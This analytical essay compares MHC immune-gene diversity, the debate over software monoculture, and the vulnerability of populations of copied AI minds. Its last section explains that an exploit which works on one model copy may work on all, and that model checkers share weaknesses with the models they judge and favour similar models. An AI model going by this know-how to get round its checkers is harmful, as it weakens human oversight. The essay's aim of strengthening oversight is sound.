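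Twenty years later, Siljestam and Rueffler (2024), in *Heterozygote advantage can explain the extraordinary diversity of immune genes*, obtained more than 100 alleles without coevolution. They kept the pathogens fixed and assumed that infections weaken a host and make further infections more harmful. A host's chance of survival was c/(K + c), where c is its condition and K is the condition that gives a 50% chance. If K is 1, a host with a condition of 100 has a 99% chance of survival and one with 200 has a 99.5% chance, so many kinds of heterozygote can be almost equally fit even if their conditions differ twofold. A homozygote with a condition of 0.1 has only a 9% chance.

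Cherry objects that this result depends on finely tuned conditions. When he changed the number of pathogens in one version from eight to seven or nine, and nothing else, most of the diversity disappeared. With seven pathogens, the best homozygotes almost always survived, so heterozygotes had little advantage. With nine, heterozygotes differed more in fitness, and a few alleles predominated. Siljestam and Rueffler had adjusted the condition of an uninfected host whenever they changed the number of pathogens, which hid this sensitivity.

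Cherry also argues that gene duplication can provide the benefits of heterozygosity. After a duplication, one chromosome can carry two different MHC alleles, and an individual with two copies of that chromosome can display as many kinds of fragment as a heterozygote. In 10,000 simulations of the same version, chromosomes with two alleles always took over within three million generations, with a median of about 139,000. MHC genes are hundreds of millions of years old, and the number of copies varies both within and between species.

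A wider display might be too harmful for such chromosomes to spread. When Cherry made excessive display lethal, high diversity persisted in 81 of 100 simulations that started with a narrowly selective allele. It rarely persisted when excessive display reduced fitness by 5%. According to eLife's assessment of *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity*, reviewers disagreed about how robust the paper's claim is.

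Heterozygote advantage could be a result of diversity that something else maintains. Most individuals would then be heterozygous, and selection would favour alleles that work well with different alleles, even if they worked badly in homozygotes. Finding fitter heterozygotes in nature therefore would not prove that heterozygote advantage created the diversity.

Direct tests of heterozygote advantage have given conflicting results. *Lifetime reproductive success is maximized with optimal major histocompatibility complex diversity* found that sticklebacks reproduced most at a level of MHC diversity below the maximum. It also cites an experiment in which mice heterozygous at all their MHC genes resisted several strains of salmonella less well than mice homozygous at all of them.

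### Experiments with adapted viruses and new alleles

Kubinak, Ruff and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental viral evolution to specific host MHC genotypes*, tested whether a virus could adapt to particular MHC types. They used three strains of mice that were nearly identical except at the MHC. In each strain, they passed Friend virus, which causes leukaemia in mice, from animal to animal for ten 12-day rounds. They then infected mice of all three MHC types with the evolved viruses. According to the University of Utah's *Biology Under Cover Abstract*, the viruses had much higher fitness and virulence in the familiar MHC type than in unfamiliar ones.

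This is strong evidence that viruses can adapt to an MHC type, but the conditions favoured adaptation because each virus infected hosts of only one type for 120 days. In a wild population with dozens or hundreds of alleles, a virus would often pass to a host with different alleles.

Wedekind, Walker and Little (2006), in *The separate and combined effects of MHC genotype*, found no such specificity when they infected mice with one of two clones of a malaria parasite. The MHC type and the parasite clone each affected the disease, but the effect of one did not depend on the other. Heterozygotes had no advantage either. However, the experiment compared existing clones and did not let parasites evolve in mice with particular MHC types. A 2022 study of wild rodents, *MHC class II genotype‐by‐pathogen genotype interaction for infection prevalence*, reports that only a couple of earlier studies,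 Kubinak and colleagues' experiment and a field study of human malaria, had found evidence that infection depended on the combination of MHC and pathogen genotypes.

*Immunogenetic novelty confers a selective advantage in host-pathogen coevolution* (Phillips, Cable and colleagues, 2018) tested whether new alleles protect their carriers. The researchers made five crosses between guppies from Trinidad and guppies from Tobago, each between populations that shared no MHC alleles, and bred the offspring for another generation. This mixed the rest of the genome and produced some fish with only one island's MHC alleles and others with both islands'. The researchers then infected the fish with *Gyrodactylus turnbulli*, a skin parasite, taken from one of the two original populations. MHC alleles from the other population were therefore new to the worms.

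The researchers measured infection in worm days, so ten worms on a fish for three days counted as 30. Among the 209 surviving fish, those with only new alleles had 35% fewer worm days than those with only familiar ones. When the researchers grouped alleles with similar binding properties into "supertypes", fish with only new supertypes had 37% fewer. The number of different alleles or supertypes a fish carried had no significant effect, so heterozygosity does not explain the result. Genes very close to the MHC might still have contributed.

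Fish with both new and familiar alleles had about as many worm days as fish with only familiar ones. This matters because a new allele in a wild population would at first occur almost entirely alongside familiar ones. Fish with both new and familiar supertypes had intermediate levels of infection, but the difference from fish with only familiar supertypes narrowly missed statistical significance. An allele may therefore need new binding properties to spread quickly. In Phillips and colleagues' simulations, at least 11% of new alleles became established, compared with at least 54% of those in a new supertype and fewer than 0.1% of alleles with no effect on fitness.

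Phillips and colleagues point out that nobody had yet shown an MHC allele going through the whole cycle of rise and decline. Their experiment tested only the advantage an allele has at the start of that cycle.

### Rare HLA types and HIV

HIV offers a test in humans because it evolves quickly within each infected person. In 2003 researchers compared the HLA types of 481 infected men in Chicago with the amount of virus in their blood before they developed AIDS or started treatment. They sorted most HLA-A and HLA-B alleles into nine supertypes. The results for the five HLA-B supertypes were:

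| Supertype | Share of HLA-B alleles | Average viral load in carriers | Average in other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| B58 | 7% | 4,617 | 15,394 |
| B62 | 9% | 13,148 | 13,148 |
| B27 | 14% | 9,783 | 14,473 |
| B44 | 26% | 14,695 | 11,971 |
| B7 | 29% | 17,234 | 10,260 |

The averages are geometric means, in copies of viral RNA per millilitre. Only the differences for B58, B27 and B7 were statistically significant. To reduce the effect of heterozygosity, the researchers also examined 220 men who had two copies of the same supertype. Men whose supertype was more common tended to have more virus. The correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but statistically significant (p = 0.008).

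HIV may therefore have adapted to common HLA types, but the rare ones may also have been inherently better at controlling it. Much of B58's advantage came from one allele, B\*57. Excluding its carriers left only 20 men with B58, and their viral load was no longer significantly lower. B62 was also rare but gave no protection. Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from the effects of an allele's other properties by comparing populations in which different HLA types are common.

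B\*57 can protect its carriers for a reason that does not depend on its rarity. Chopera, Woodman and colleagues (2008) explain in *Transmission of HIV-1 CTL Escape Variants* that T cells in people with this allele attack parts of the virus that are important to its function. Mutations that help the virus avoid this attack may also weaken it. People with other HLA types survived better if they caught these weakened viruses, so an allele can benefit people who do not carry it.

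Such weakening may not last. In *In vivo virulence of MHC-adapted AIDS virus serially-passaged through MHC-mismatched hosts*, Seki, Nomura and colleagues (2017) took a virus related to HIV that had adapted to one monkey MHC type and passed it through monkeys with other types, and its virulence increased. The virus could adapt to new hosts, as the Red Queen hypothesis requires, but the experiment does not show that it adapted most to common types. HIV has infected people for only a few generations, so it cannot have produced most of the diversity in human HLA genes.

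### Alleles older than species

Some groups of HLA-A and HLA-B alleles are older than the split between humans and chimpanzees. This would be very unlikely without selection. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the probability that two copies of a gene remain in separate lineages for t generations is about e^(−t/20,000). If the split occurred six million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, t is 240,000 and the probability is about six in a million.

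*Evolutionary genetics of immunological supertypes reveals two faces of the Red Queen* (2017) examined one kind of MHC gene in 1,675 guppies and related fish from 59 populations. It sorted 539 alleles into 15 supertypes, which are groups of alleles with similar binding properties. Fish from two genera that had separated more than 20 million years ago shared supertypes but no alleles. Individual alleles had apparently been replaced while the supertypes persisted, although similar binding properties could also have evolved independently.

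In the simulations of *Red Queen Processes Drive Positive Selection on Major Histocompatibility Complex (MHC) Genes* (2015), coevolution with parasites usually kept groups of related alleles no longer than chance would, although favouring alleles whenever they become rare might be expected to preserve old ones. It spread new variants much better than heterozygote advantage did. The rapid change in MHC genes and the survival of ancient types may therefore have different causes. Phillips and colleagues suggest that hybridisation could also explain why species share some alleles, since an allele that is new to a species would have an advantage there.

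### Choosing mates by immune genes

Mate choice can also preserve MHC diversity. If animals prefer partners whose MHC alleles differ from their own, their offspring are more likely to be heterozygous. This preference also gives rare alleles an advantage that does not depend on parasites. If each animal has one MHC type and accepts only partners of a different type, an animal whose type makes up 1% of the population is acceptable to 99% of potential partners, while one whose type makes up 60% is acceptable to only 40%. The preference might evolve because of parasites or because it prevents mating with close relatives, which often share MHC alleles.

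Experiments have found MHC-related mating patterns in mice and sticklebacks, but the evidence in humans is mixed. In a Swiss experiment published in 1995, women smelled T-shirts that men had worn for two nights. Women who were not taking the contraceptive pill tended to prefer the odours of men with HLA types dissimilar to their own, while those taking it tended to prefer the odours of men with similar types. Later studies of odour preferences have had conflicting results. Some comparisons of couples have found less HLA similarity than expected by chance, while others have found no difference. People often choose partners of similar ancestry, who are more likely to share HLA alleles, and this could hide a preference for dissimilar HLA types.

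### Diversity without a twofold advantage

Even if parasites maintain MHC diversity by selecting against common alleles, this selection could be far too weak to offset the cost of males. As a rough guide, selection outweighs chance when the population size times the fitness advantage is much greater than one. In a population of 100,000, a rare allele with an advantage of 0.1% gives a product of 100. Selection this weak could help preserve many alleles but would barely slow a clone that doubled relative to the sexual population every generation.

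The guppy experiment suggests roughly how harmful the parasites would have to be. Suppose that a fish with familiar alleles loses 20% of its offspring to worms, and that the damage is proportional to the number of worm days. A fish with only new alleles would have 35% fewer worm days and lose 13% of its offspring, so it would leave about 9% more offspring than the other fish. It would leave twice as many only if the fish with familiar alleles lost about 74% of its offspring to worms. Phillips and colleagues found no effect of MHC type on deaths in the laboratory, though they note that even one extra worm can reduce a guppy's chance of survival in the wild.

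Sex might also take more than one generation to provide the benefit seen in the guppies. If a female with only familiar alleles mated with a male with only new ones, their offspring would have both. Guppies with both kinds had about as many worm days as those with only familiar alleles. Some of the grandchildren could have only new alleles, but by then a clone with a twofold advantage would have quadrupled relative to the sexual population.

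Clonal fish can have diverse immune genes too. *Red Queen revisited* compared the Amazon molly with one of its two sexual parent species at an immune gene outside the MHC. Amazon mollies with two sets of chromosomes had slightly more diverse genotypes than the sexual species, perhaps because they inherited alleles from both parent species. *Diversity of MHC IIB genes and parasitism in hybrids* cites a study of gibel carp that found signs of selection for change at more positions in the MHC protein in the clonal form than in the sexual form. The clonal fish also had heavier infections of a parasite specific to their species. Parasites may therefore select for changes in MHC genes even in fish that reproduce clonally.

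## Attacks on the most common software platform

A parasite that can infect one member of a clone can usually infect the rest. Similarly, computers that depend on the same operating system or other software platform share its flaws. Some security experts therefore argue that attackers prefer the platform with the most users, so its users' risk rises with its market share.

An essay on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls this extra risk the "monoculture penalty" and gives two reasons for it. Popular products make attractive targets, and malware (malicious software such as viruses and worms) spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches run the product it infects.

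Suppose each computer infected by a worm contacts ten others at random before its owner removes the worm. If 95% of computers run the targeted platform and its defences stop 80% of attacks, each infected computer infects 1.9 others on average, and the outbreak grows. If only 5% run it, each infected computer infects 0.5 others on average even with no defences, and the outbreak dies out.

### The dispute over monoculture

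In early 2002, two biologists compared computer viruses with biological ones in a letter quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). They warned that an "electronic monoculture" improves communication but increases the risk of contagion. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance, made the argument widely known. The experts wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. The security company @stake dismissed Daniel Geer over the report and, according to EDRi, said he had not obtained its approval to publish. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared software with farming, where monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser.

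Critics replied that diversity is expensive and hard to achieve. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten unrelated systems equally, an attack on one would threaten only about 10% of its machines. But he thought it would be almost impossible to find more than three systems for personal computers.

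Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts, later had doubts too. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) observed that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. He also argued that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less skilled staff, and that two kinds of system provide little more diversity than one.

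Schneier added that a network is only about as secure as its weakest part. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two systems, independently. The chance of breaking into at least one is 19%, but the chance of breaking into both is 1%. Diversity therefore makes an organisation less safe if one break-in exposes everything, and safer if the organisation can keep working with the other system. Geer himself later wrote in ACM Queue that the most puzzling question in the debate was whether having all computers alike helps or harms security.

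### The attacker's choice

O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when criminals would start writing malware for Apple's Macs. In his model, an attacker's expected return from a platform is its share of computers multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that the majority platform has a share f and its defences stop a fraction d of attacks, while the minority platform has no defences. If every computer is equally valuable, the majority platform is the better target as long as

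(1 − d)f > 1 − f

If the majority platform has a 95% share and the minority platform 5%, attacks on either bring the same return when 1 − d = 5/95, where d is the fraction of attacks that the majority platform's defences stop. The majority platform therefore stays the better target until d reaches about 94.7%.

| Majority platform's share | Attacks its defences must stop before the minority is the better target |
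|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 83% | 80% |
| 95% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

If the minority platform also has defences, the majority platform needs better ones to keep attackers from concentrating on it. In *Malware and Market Share*, Arce (2016) gives an example in which Windows has 85% of computers and the Mac has 4%, and the Mac's defences stop 80% of attacks. Attackers would concentrate on Windows until its defences stopped about 99%. A Windows user could be much less likely than a Mac user to suffer from any particular attack, but would face many more attacks.

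Some computers are also worth more to attackers than others. If two platforms had equal defences and shares of 95% and 5%, they would be equally attractive to an attacker who could earn 19 times as much from each computer on the smaller platform. O'Donnell acknowledged this limitation in an article on MacSurfer, contrasting the computers that control Iranian centrifuges with a grandmother's PC.

Attackers also save money by reusing tools. Suppose that 95% of a million computers run one platform, whose defences stop 96% of attacks, and the other 5% run an undefended one. If each computer is worth $1 to an attacker, the majority yields $38,000 and the minority yields $50,000. An attacker who already has tools for the majority will still not switch if new ones cost more than $12,000. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that there was no real market for Mac malware in 2012, so attackers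 had to build their own tools. SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story* reports that the criminal suppliers serving attackers on Windows had taken twenty years to develop. It also quotes the security researcher Charlie Miller, who described the Mac as "safer, but less secure", like a farmhouse in the country with no locks.

Unlike O'Donnell's model, which takes market shares as given, Arce's lets users leave a platform that attackers target. In equilibrium, the ratio of the two platforms' shares is the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform with three times as many users as its rival must be one ninth as vulnerable. Arce cites 2016 shares of 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac. For the formula to produce those shares, the Mac would have to be about 147 times as vulnerable as Windows, but a specialist quoted by Scientific American saw little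 difference in security between recent versions of the two systems. Malware therefore probably does not determine most people's choice of computer.

### Do attackers follow market share?

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software protected every Windows computer and stopped 80% of new malware, while Mac users had none. On those assumptions, Macs would become attractive to attackers once they made up about 16.7% of computers. But in April 2012, a malicious program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs when their share was about 11%, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012).

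O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. The least effective product in one test detected 93% of malware, which would lower the threshold to a 6.5% market share. But Apple had passed that share years earlier, so the corrected model predicts attacks too early unless the cost of new tools delayed them. Test results may also overstate protection in practice. *Comparing Victims of Phishing and Malware Attacks* (2015), a survey of victims, found no sign that using a virus scanner reduced the risk of malware. Estimates of Apple's share also varied. Securelist puts it at just over 5% worldwide in 2011, the year when sellers of fake antivirus software began to target Macs. The model explains why attackers neglected Macs for so long, but its inputs are too uncertain to predict when they would stop doing so.

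The survey also found that Windows users were more likely to be victims of malware but no more likely to fall for phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing information. Phishing depends little on the operating system, so this difference suggests that Windows users were not simply more careless. The survey does not show whether criminals chose Windows because it was popular or because it was easier to attack.

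Attacks are different from flaws that researchers find and report, and the two do not always increase together. A popular product attracts more researchers, so it may have more reported flaws even if it is no less secure. A 2007 project called the Month of Apple Bugs revealed many exploitable flaws in the Mac, but Securelist reports that widespread criminal interest came only about four years later.

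Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 "zero-days" in 2025, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. According to SANS, 47 of the 90 were in products for individual users, and by vendor, 25 were in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's and eight in Apple's.

Microsoft's lead is consistent with attackers preferring popular products, but it is weak evidence. Each company sells many products with different numbers of users, and the count gives a flaw used against ten people the same weight as one used against ten million. The other 43 flaws were in business technology, and TechInformed attributes this record number to the value of the access that such technology provides. Google attributed more attacks to companies selling spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. Spyware customers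 usually want particular people's data, so they attack whatever those people use. To test the claim about market share, researchers would need infection rates per user on each platform, which can't be calculated from a count of flaws.

A product can also be a valuable target without being on most computers, if many organisations trust it with sensitive files. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending files securely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and about 90 million people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models shared services, from cloud providers to AI models, and predicts that a rational attacker will concentrate on one once enough institutions depend on it.

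### Accidents that affect every copy

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), it affected 8.5 million systems and cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion. The outage shows how much damage a shared fault can do, but it is not evidence that attackers prefer common platforms, because no attacker was involved.

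Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance each year of releasing an update that disables all its customers' computers. If everyone uses one supplier, there is a 1% chance that every computer fails. If ten independent suppliers have equal shares, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least one releases such an update, but usually only a tenth of computers then fail. Diversity makes a catastrophe much less likely, but an average of 1% of computers fail each year in both cases, and customers of a rare product are no safer than anyone else.

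When attackers choose their targets, using a rare product can also reduce the average risk. If criminals can attack only one product a year, they will choose the one with the highest return and leave users of the others alone.

Separately developed products do not always fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a comparison of operating systems all built to the POSIX standard. Even the two most different systems had a 9.7% rate of shared failures when handling basic requests from programs.

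### Making identical programs differ

Replacing half of an organisation's computers is expensive, but its copies of one program can be made to differ automatically. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, proposed this by analogy with biological diversity. They tested it against a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for. The excess overwrites nearby memory and can make the program run the attacker's instructions. For a simple attack, the attacker must know how the memory is arranged, and randomly varying the amount set aside disrupted such an attack.

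If a program's critical data could be in any of 256 equally likely positions, an attack designed for one position would work on about one computer in 256. But if the program always restarted with the same arrangement, an attacker who could keep trying would need about 128 attempts on average.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The experts at the workshop supported the plan because they thought that most attacks exploited badly chosen settings, and specialists could choose the right settings once and apply them to every machine. They expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the software itself, and recommended randomizing memory layouts, as Windows Vista already did for the operating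 system. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, also defended combining a monoculture with automated diversity.

Random layouts often turn a break-in into a crash, which is little help to a military unit that needs its computers to keep running. They also don't stop people from installing malware themselves, such as Flashback, which posed as an update for Adobe's Flash player. According to the ;login: article, random layouts and other new protections in Windows had done little to reduce the amount of malware.

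Another method is to run several varied copies of a program on the same input and compare their behaviour. Cox, Evans and colleagues explain in *N-Variant Systems* that an attacker would then have to compromise every copy with the same input. For example, if two copies share no memory addresses, an attack that relies on a particular address can work on at most one of them.

Using different operating systems can also protect against attacks if the systems have few flaws in common. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined 18 years of reported flaws in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few flaws in common. The study may have missed shared flaws that nobody had noticed. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) likewise concludes that, although many flaws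 occur in more than one system, fewer are common to all when several are combined.

An attacker may still need only a few exploits (methods of using a flaw to break in). *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) observes that if 90% of machines run one of three or four sets of software, one exploit for each set is enough to threaten all of those machines. This supports Schneier's point that a few kinds of system provide much less protection than the diversity of a biological population.

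### How far the parallel with parasites goes

A parasite strain leaves more descendants when the hosts it can infect are common. Similarly, a mass attack earns more when the software it targets is widely used. In both cases the response is delayed. Parasites take generations to adapt to a common host, and criminals took years to develop tools for the Mac after researchers showed it was vulnerable.

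However, attackers can plan, while parasites adapt only to hosts they have already met. Attackers can study a rare platform because one of its users is valuable, or save an exploit until they need it. A criminal group can also keep tools for several platforms, whereas a parasite in the matching-alleles model loses the ability to infect one host type when it adapts to another.

Software defenders can also plan. A company can write a fix once and send it to every copy, while a resistance allele spreads through a host population only as its carriers reproduce, over many generations. A larger market share also lets the company spread the cost of the fix over more users. A common platform can therefore become safer while staying common, whereas a common clone has to wait for a helpful mutation. The fix still has to arrive in time. According to MacSurfer's article, Apple took 48 days to release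 an update for the flaw that Flashback used, although Oracle had already fixed it in other versions of the software. Changing every copy at once is also risky, since CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers the same way a security fix would have.

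## What adaptive adversaries imply for populations of copied minds

A copied mind is a digital mind that runs as many instances of one original, which could be an AI model or an emulation (a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain). Copies resemble genetically identical organisms, because a method of deceiving or corrupting one may work on the rest. If adversaries adapt to common minds as parasites adapt to common hosts, varied minds might be safer than an equal number of copies.

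### Copies today and in forecasts

Groups of AI copies already work together. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 instances of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. They reportedly produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. According to Anthropic, each instance claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that no two would work on the same problem.

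Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the size of each clan at possibly billions or even trillions of copies.

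In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake. Such a group could save one trusted state of a mind and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A fresh copy would replace each worker after a short period, which would keep the workers' values from drifting. Shulman treated this uniformity as a source of trust and did not discuss whether one weakness could affect every copy.

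### The argument for variety

The case for varied minds rests on five premises.

1. Adversaries adapt to the minds they encounter.

2. Their success depends on a mind's particular make-up, so a method that works on one mind fails on some others.

3. A weakness in one copy is present in all of them.

4. Variety limits how many minds one method can reach.

5. This benefit is worth the cost of variety.

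None of these premises involves sex. A company could provide the variety by building several models and copying each of them. The argument therefore does not need the hardest step in the biological argument, which is to show that a sexual population can outdo a diverse set of clones.

Criminals have targeted software as it became popular, which supports the first premise. The second is true of only some attacks. A good enough forged document might deceive any kind of mind that relied on it. Variety doesn't protect a population against such an attack, just as rarity doesn't protect a host against a parasite that can infect every host.

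### How alike copies are

*Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* reports that all 16 instances got stuck on the same bug at once while compiling Linux. Carlini then used an existing compiler for most of the files, which let the instances work on different bugs. This is only weak evidence that the instances share a weakness, because they were all working on the same program, and 16 human programmers might have got stuck there too.

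Copies can also behave differently from one another. Ciprian's *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results* describes an experiment in which Gao and Xiao gave 150 instances of an AI coding agent identical data, hypotheses and instructions. The instances reached substantially different results because they chose different but reasonable methods of analysis. An earlier study had found a similar spread among 164 human research teams.

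These results show that copies do not always make the same choices, but not that different copies would resist different attacks. Suppose chance and context let each copy resist an attack 30% of the time. One attempt on each copy would succeed against 70% of them, and three attempts on each would succeed against about 97% if the outcomes were independent. Random variation between copies therefore gives little protection against an adversary who can keep trying.

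Memory could make a more lasting difference. Hanson's ems start out identical but have different experiences after copying, so some might learn to recognise an attack that still deceives others. Shulman's system of replacing workers with fresh copies would prevent this, because each replacement would remove what the worker had learned from the attack along with any corruption. The adversary would then face the same inexperienced mind again.

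### How much variety would save

Suppose a population contains k equally common variants of a mind. An adversary develops an exploit, here a method of attack that works on every copy of one variant. The exploit also works on each other variant with probability τ. It always reaches the first variant's share of the population, 1/k, and on average it reaches a fraction τ of the rest. The expected share is therefore

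1/k + τ(1 − 1/k)

| Variants (k) | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The share never falls below τ, however many variants there are. When τ is 0.6, increasing the number of variants from ten to 1,000 only reduces the expected share from 64% to 60%. Keeping ten variants but halving τ to 0.3 reduces it to 37%. Variety in names, manufacturers or source code helps little unless the weaknesses differ too.

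The average also doesn't show how likely a total loss is. With ten variants and a τ of 0.6, an exploit that works on one variant has about a 1% chance (0.6^9) of working on all ten if it succeeds or fails on each of the others independently. If it instead works on either all the others or none, that chance is 60%. The expected share of variants it works on is 64% in both cases.

An adversary may also develop more than one exploit. With ten variants and no carry-over, exploits for three of them reach 30% of the population. If τ is 0.6 and outcomes are independent, they reach about 96%, because each remaining variant escapes only if it resists all three.

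### Errors that different models share

The best evidence about whether AI models have different weaknesses comes from their mistakes in tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

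| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Buying from different companies does not guarantee variety. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

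Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Suppose one of three wrong answers is especially tempting, and a model that errs chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Two models that erred independently would then agree 44% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if all three were equally tempting. An adversary might still be able to exploit the tempting mistake, but the agreement would not show that the models had inherited the same flaw.

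Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed another measure, which corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two independent models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, both are right on 81%. They choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 91% would score about 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

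Both studies suggest that the most capable models, which people are most likely to use widely, are less varied than you would expect from their number. But the 60% from Helm can't be used as τ, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model erred on half of the questions that the first got wrong, and chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it would repeat only 30% of the first model's errors. Exam questions also may not reveal the weaknesses that adversaries use. Attacks can carry over from one model to another, but to estimate τ, researchers would have to test the same attacks on many models.

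Shared errors are a particular problem when one mind checks another's work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that AI agents built on one model may agree because they are wrong in the same way. An attack that deceives a worker will also deceive a checker that is a copy with exactly the same weaknesses.

Using a different model as the checker may not solve this problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

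### Shared algorithms without an adversary

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when many organisations rely on one algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can fall even without a sudden failure. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than each organisation's own judgement. For example, if all employers use the same algorithm to rank applicants, they all overlook the same good candidates.

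Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, so some of the agreement may have been correct.

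Later work disputes how harmful monoculture is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that everyone could share an ensemble, a system that combines several algorithms. In its comparisons, the shared ensemble performed best, separate algorithms were a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm was further behind.

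None of these hiring models includes an adversary who adapts, so they show how monoculture affects accuracy, not security. Under attack, an ensemble could be either safer or more dangerous than separate minds. Suppose that three models decide by majority vote and that an adversary has an exploit for one of them. The exploit defeats the vote if it also works on at least one of the other two. If the outcomes are independent, this has a probability of

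1 − (1 − τ)² = 2τ − τ²

If the three models instead worked separately, each doing a third of the work, the exploit would reach an average share of 1/3 + 2τ/3. If τ is 0.2, the exploit reaches 36% of the work on average with the ensemble and 47% with separate models. If τ is 0.6, the figures are 84% and 73%. An ensemble therefore does better on average only if its members' weaknesses differ enough to keep τ below one third, and a failed vote affects everyone who relies on it.

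### Programs that evolve against other programs

Computer experiments can show more directly how an adaptive adversary affects a population of designs. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps. He aimed to sort 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. In each generation, the better-performing half of 65,536 networks exchanged parts to produce the next generation.

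Without an adversary, the population usually got stuck on one or a few flawed designs, and the best network it produced needed 65 steps. Hillis then added "parasites", sets of 10 to 20 test cases that evolved to reveal the networks' errors. When many networks shared a flaw, test cases that exposed it spread, and the networks kept changing. The best network now needed 61 steps, one more than the best known human design.

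This is a clear example of adaptive adversaries selecting against a common weakness. However, Hillis used variety to find one good network, and a company could do the same and then copy the result. Part of the improvement also came from more efficient testing, because the evolving test cases were harder than random ones. The networks recombined both with and without parasites, so the experiment does not show whether recombination protected them. Hillis did not try to apply the results to biology.

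*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied the game Core War, in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and modified the warriors, and the researchers kept the most successful ones. In the first experiment, they evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written opponents.

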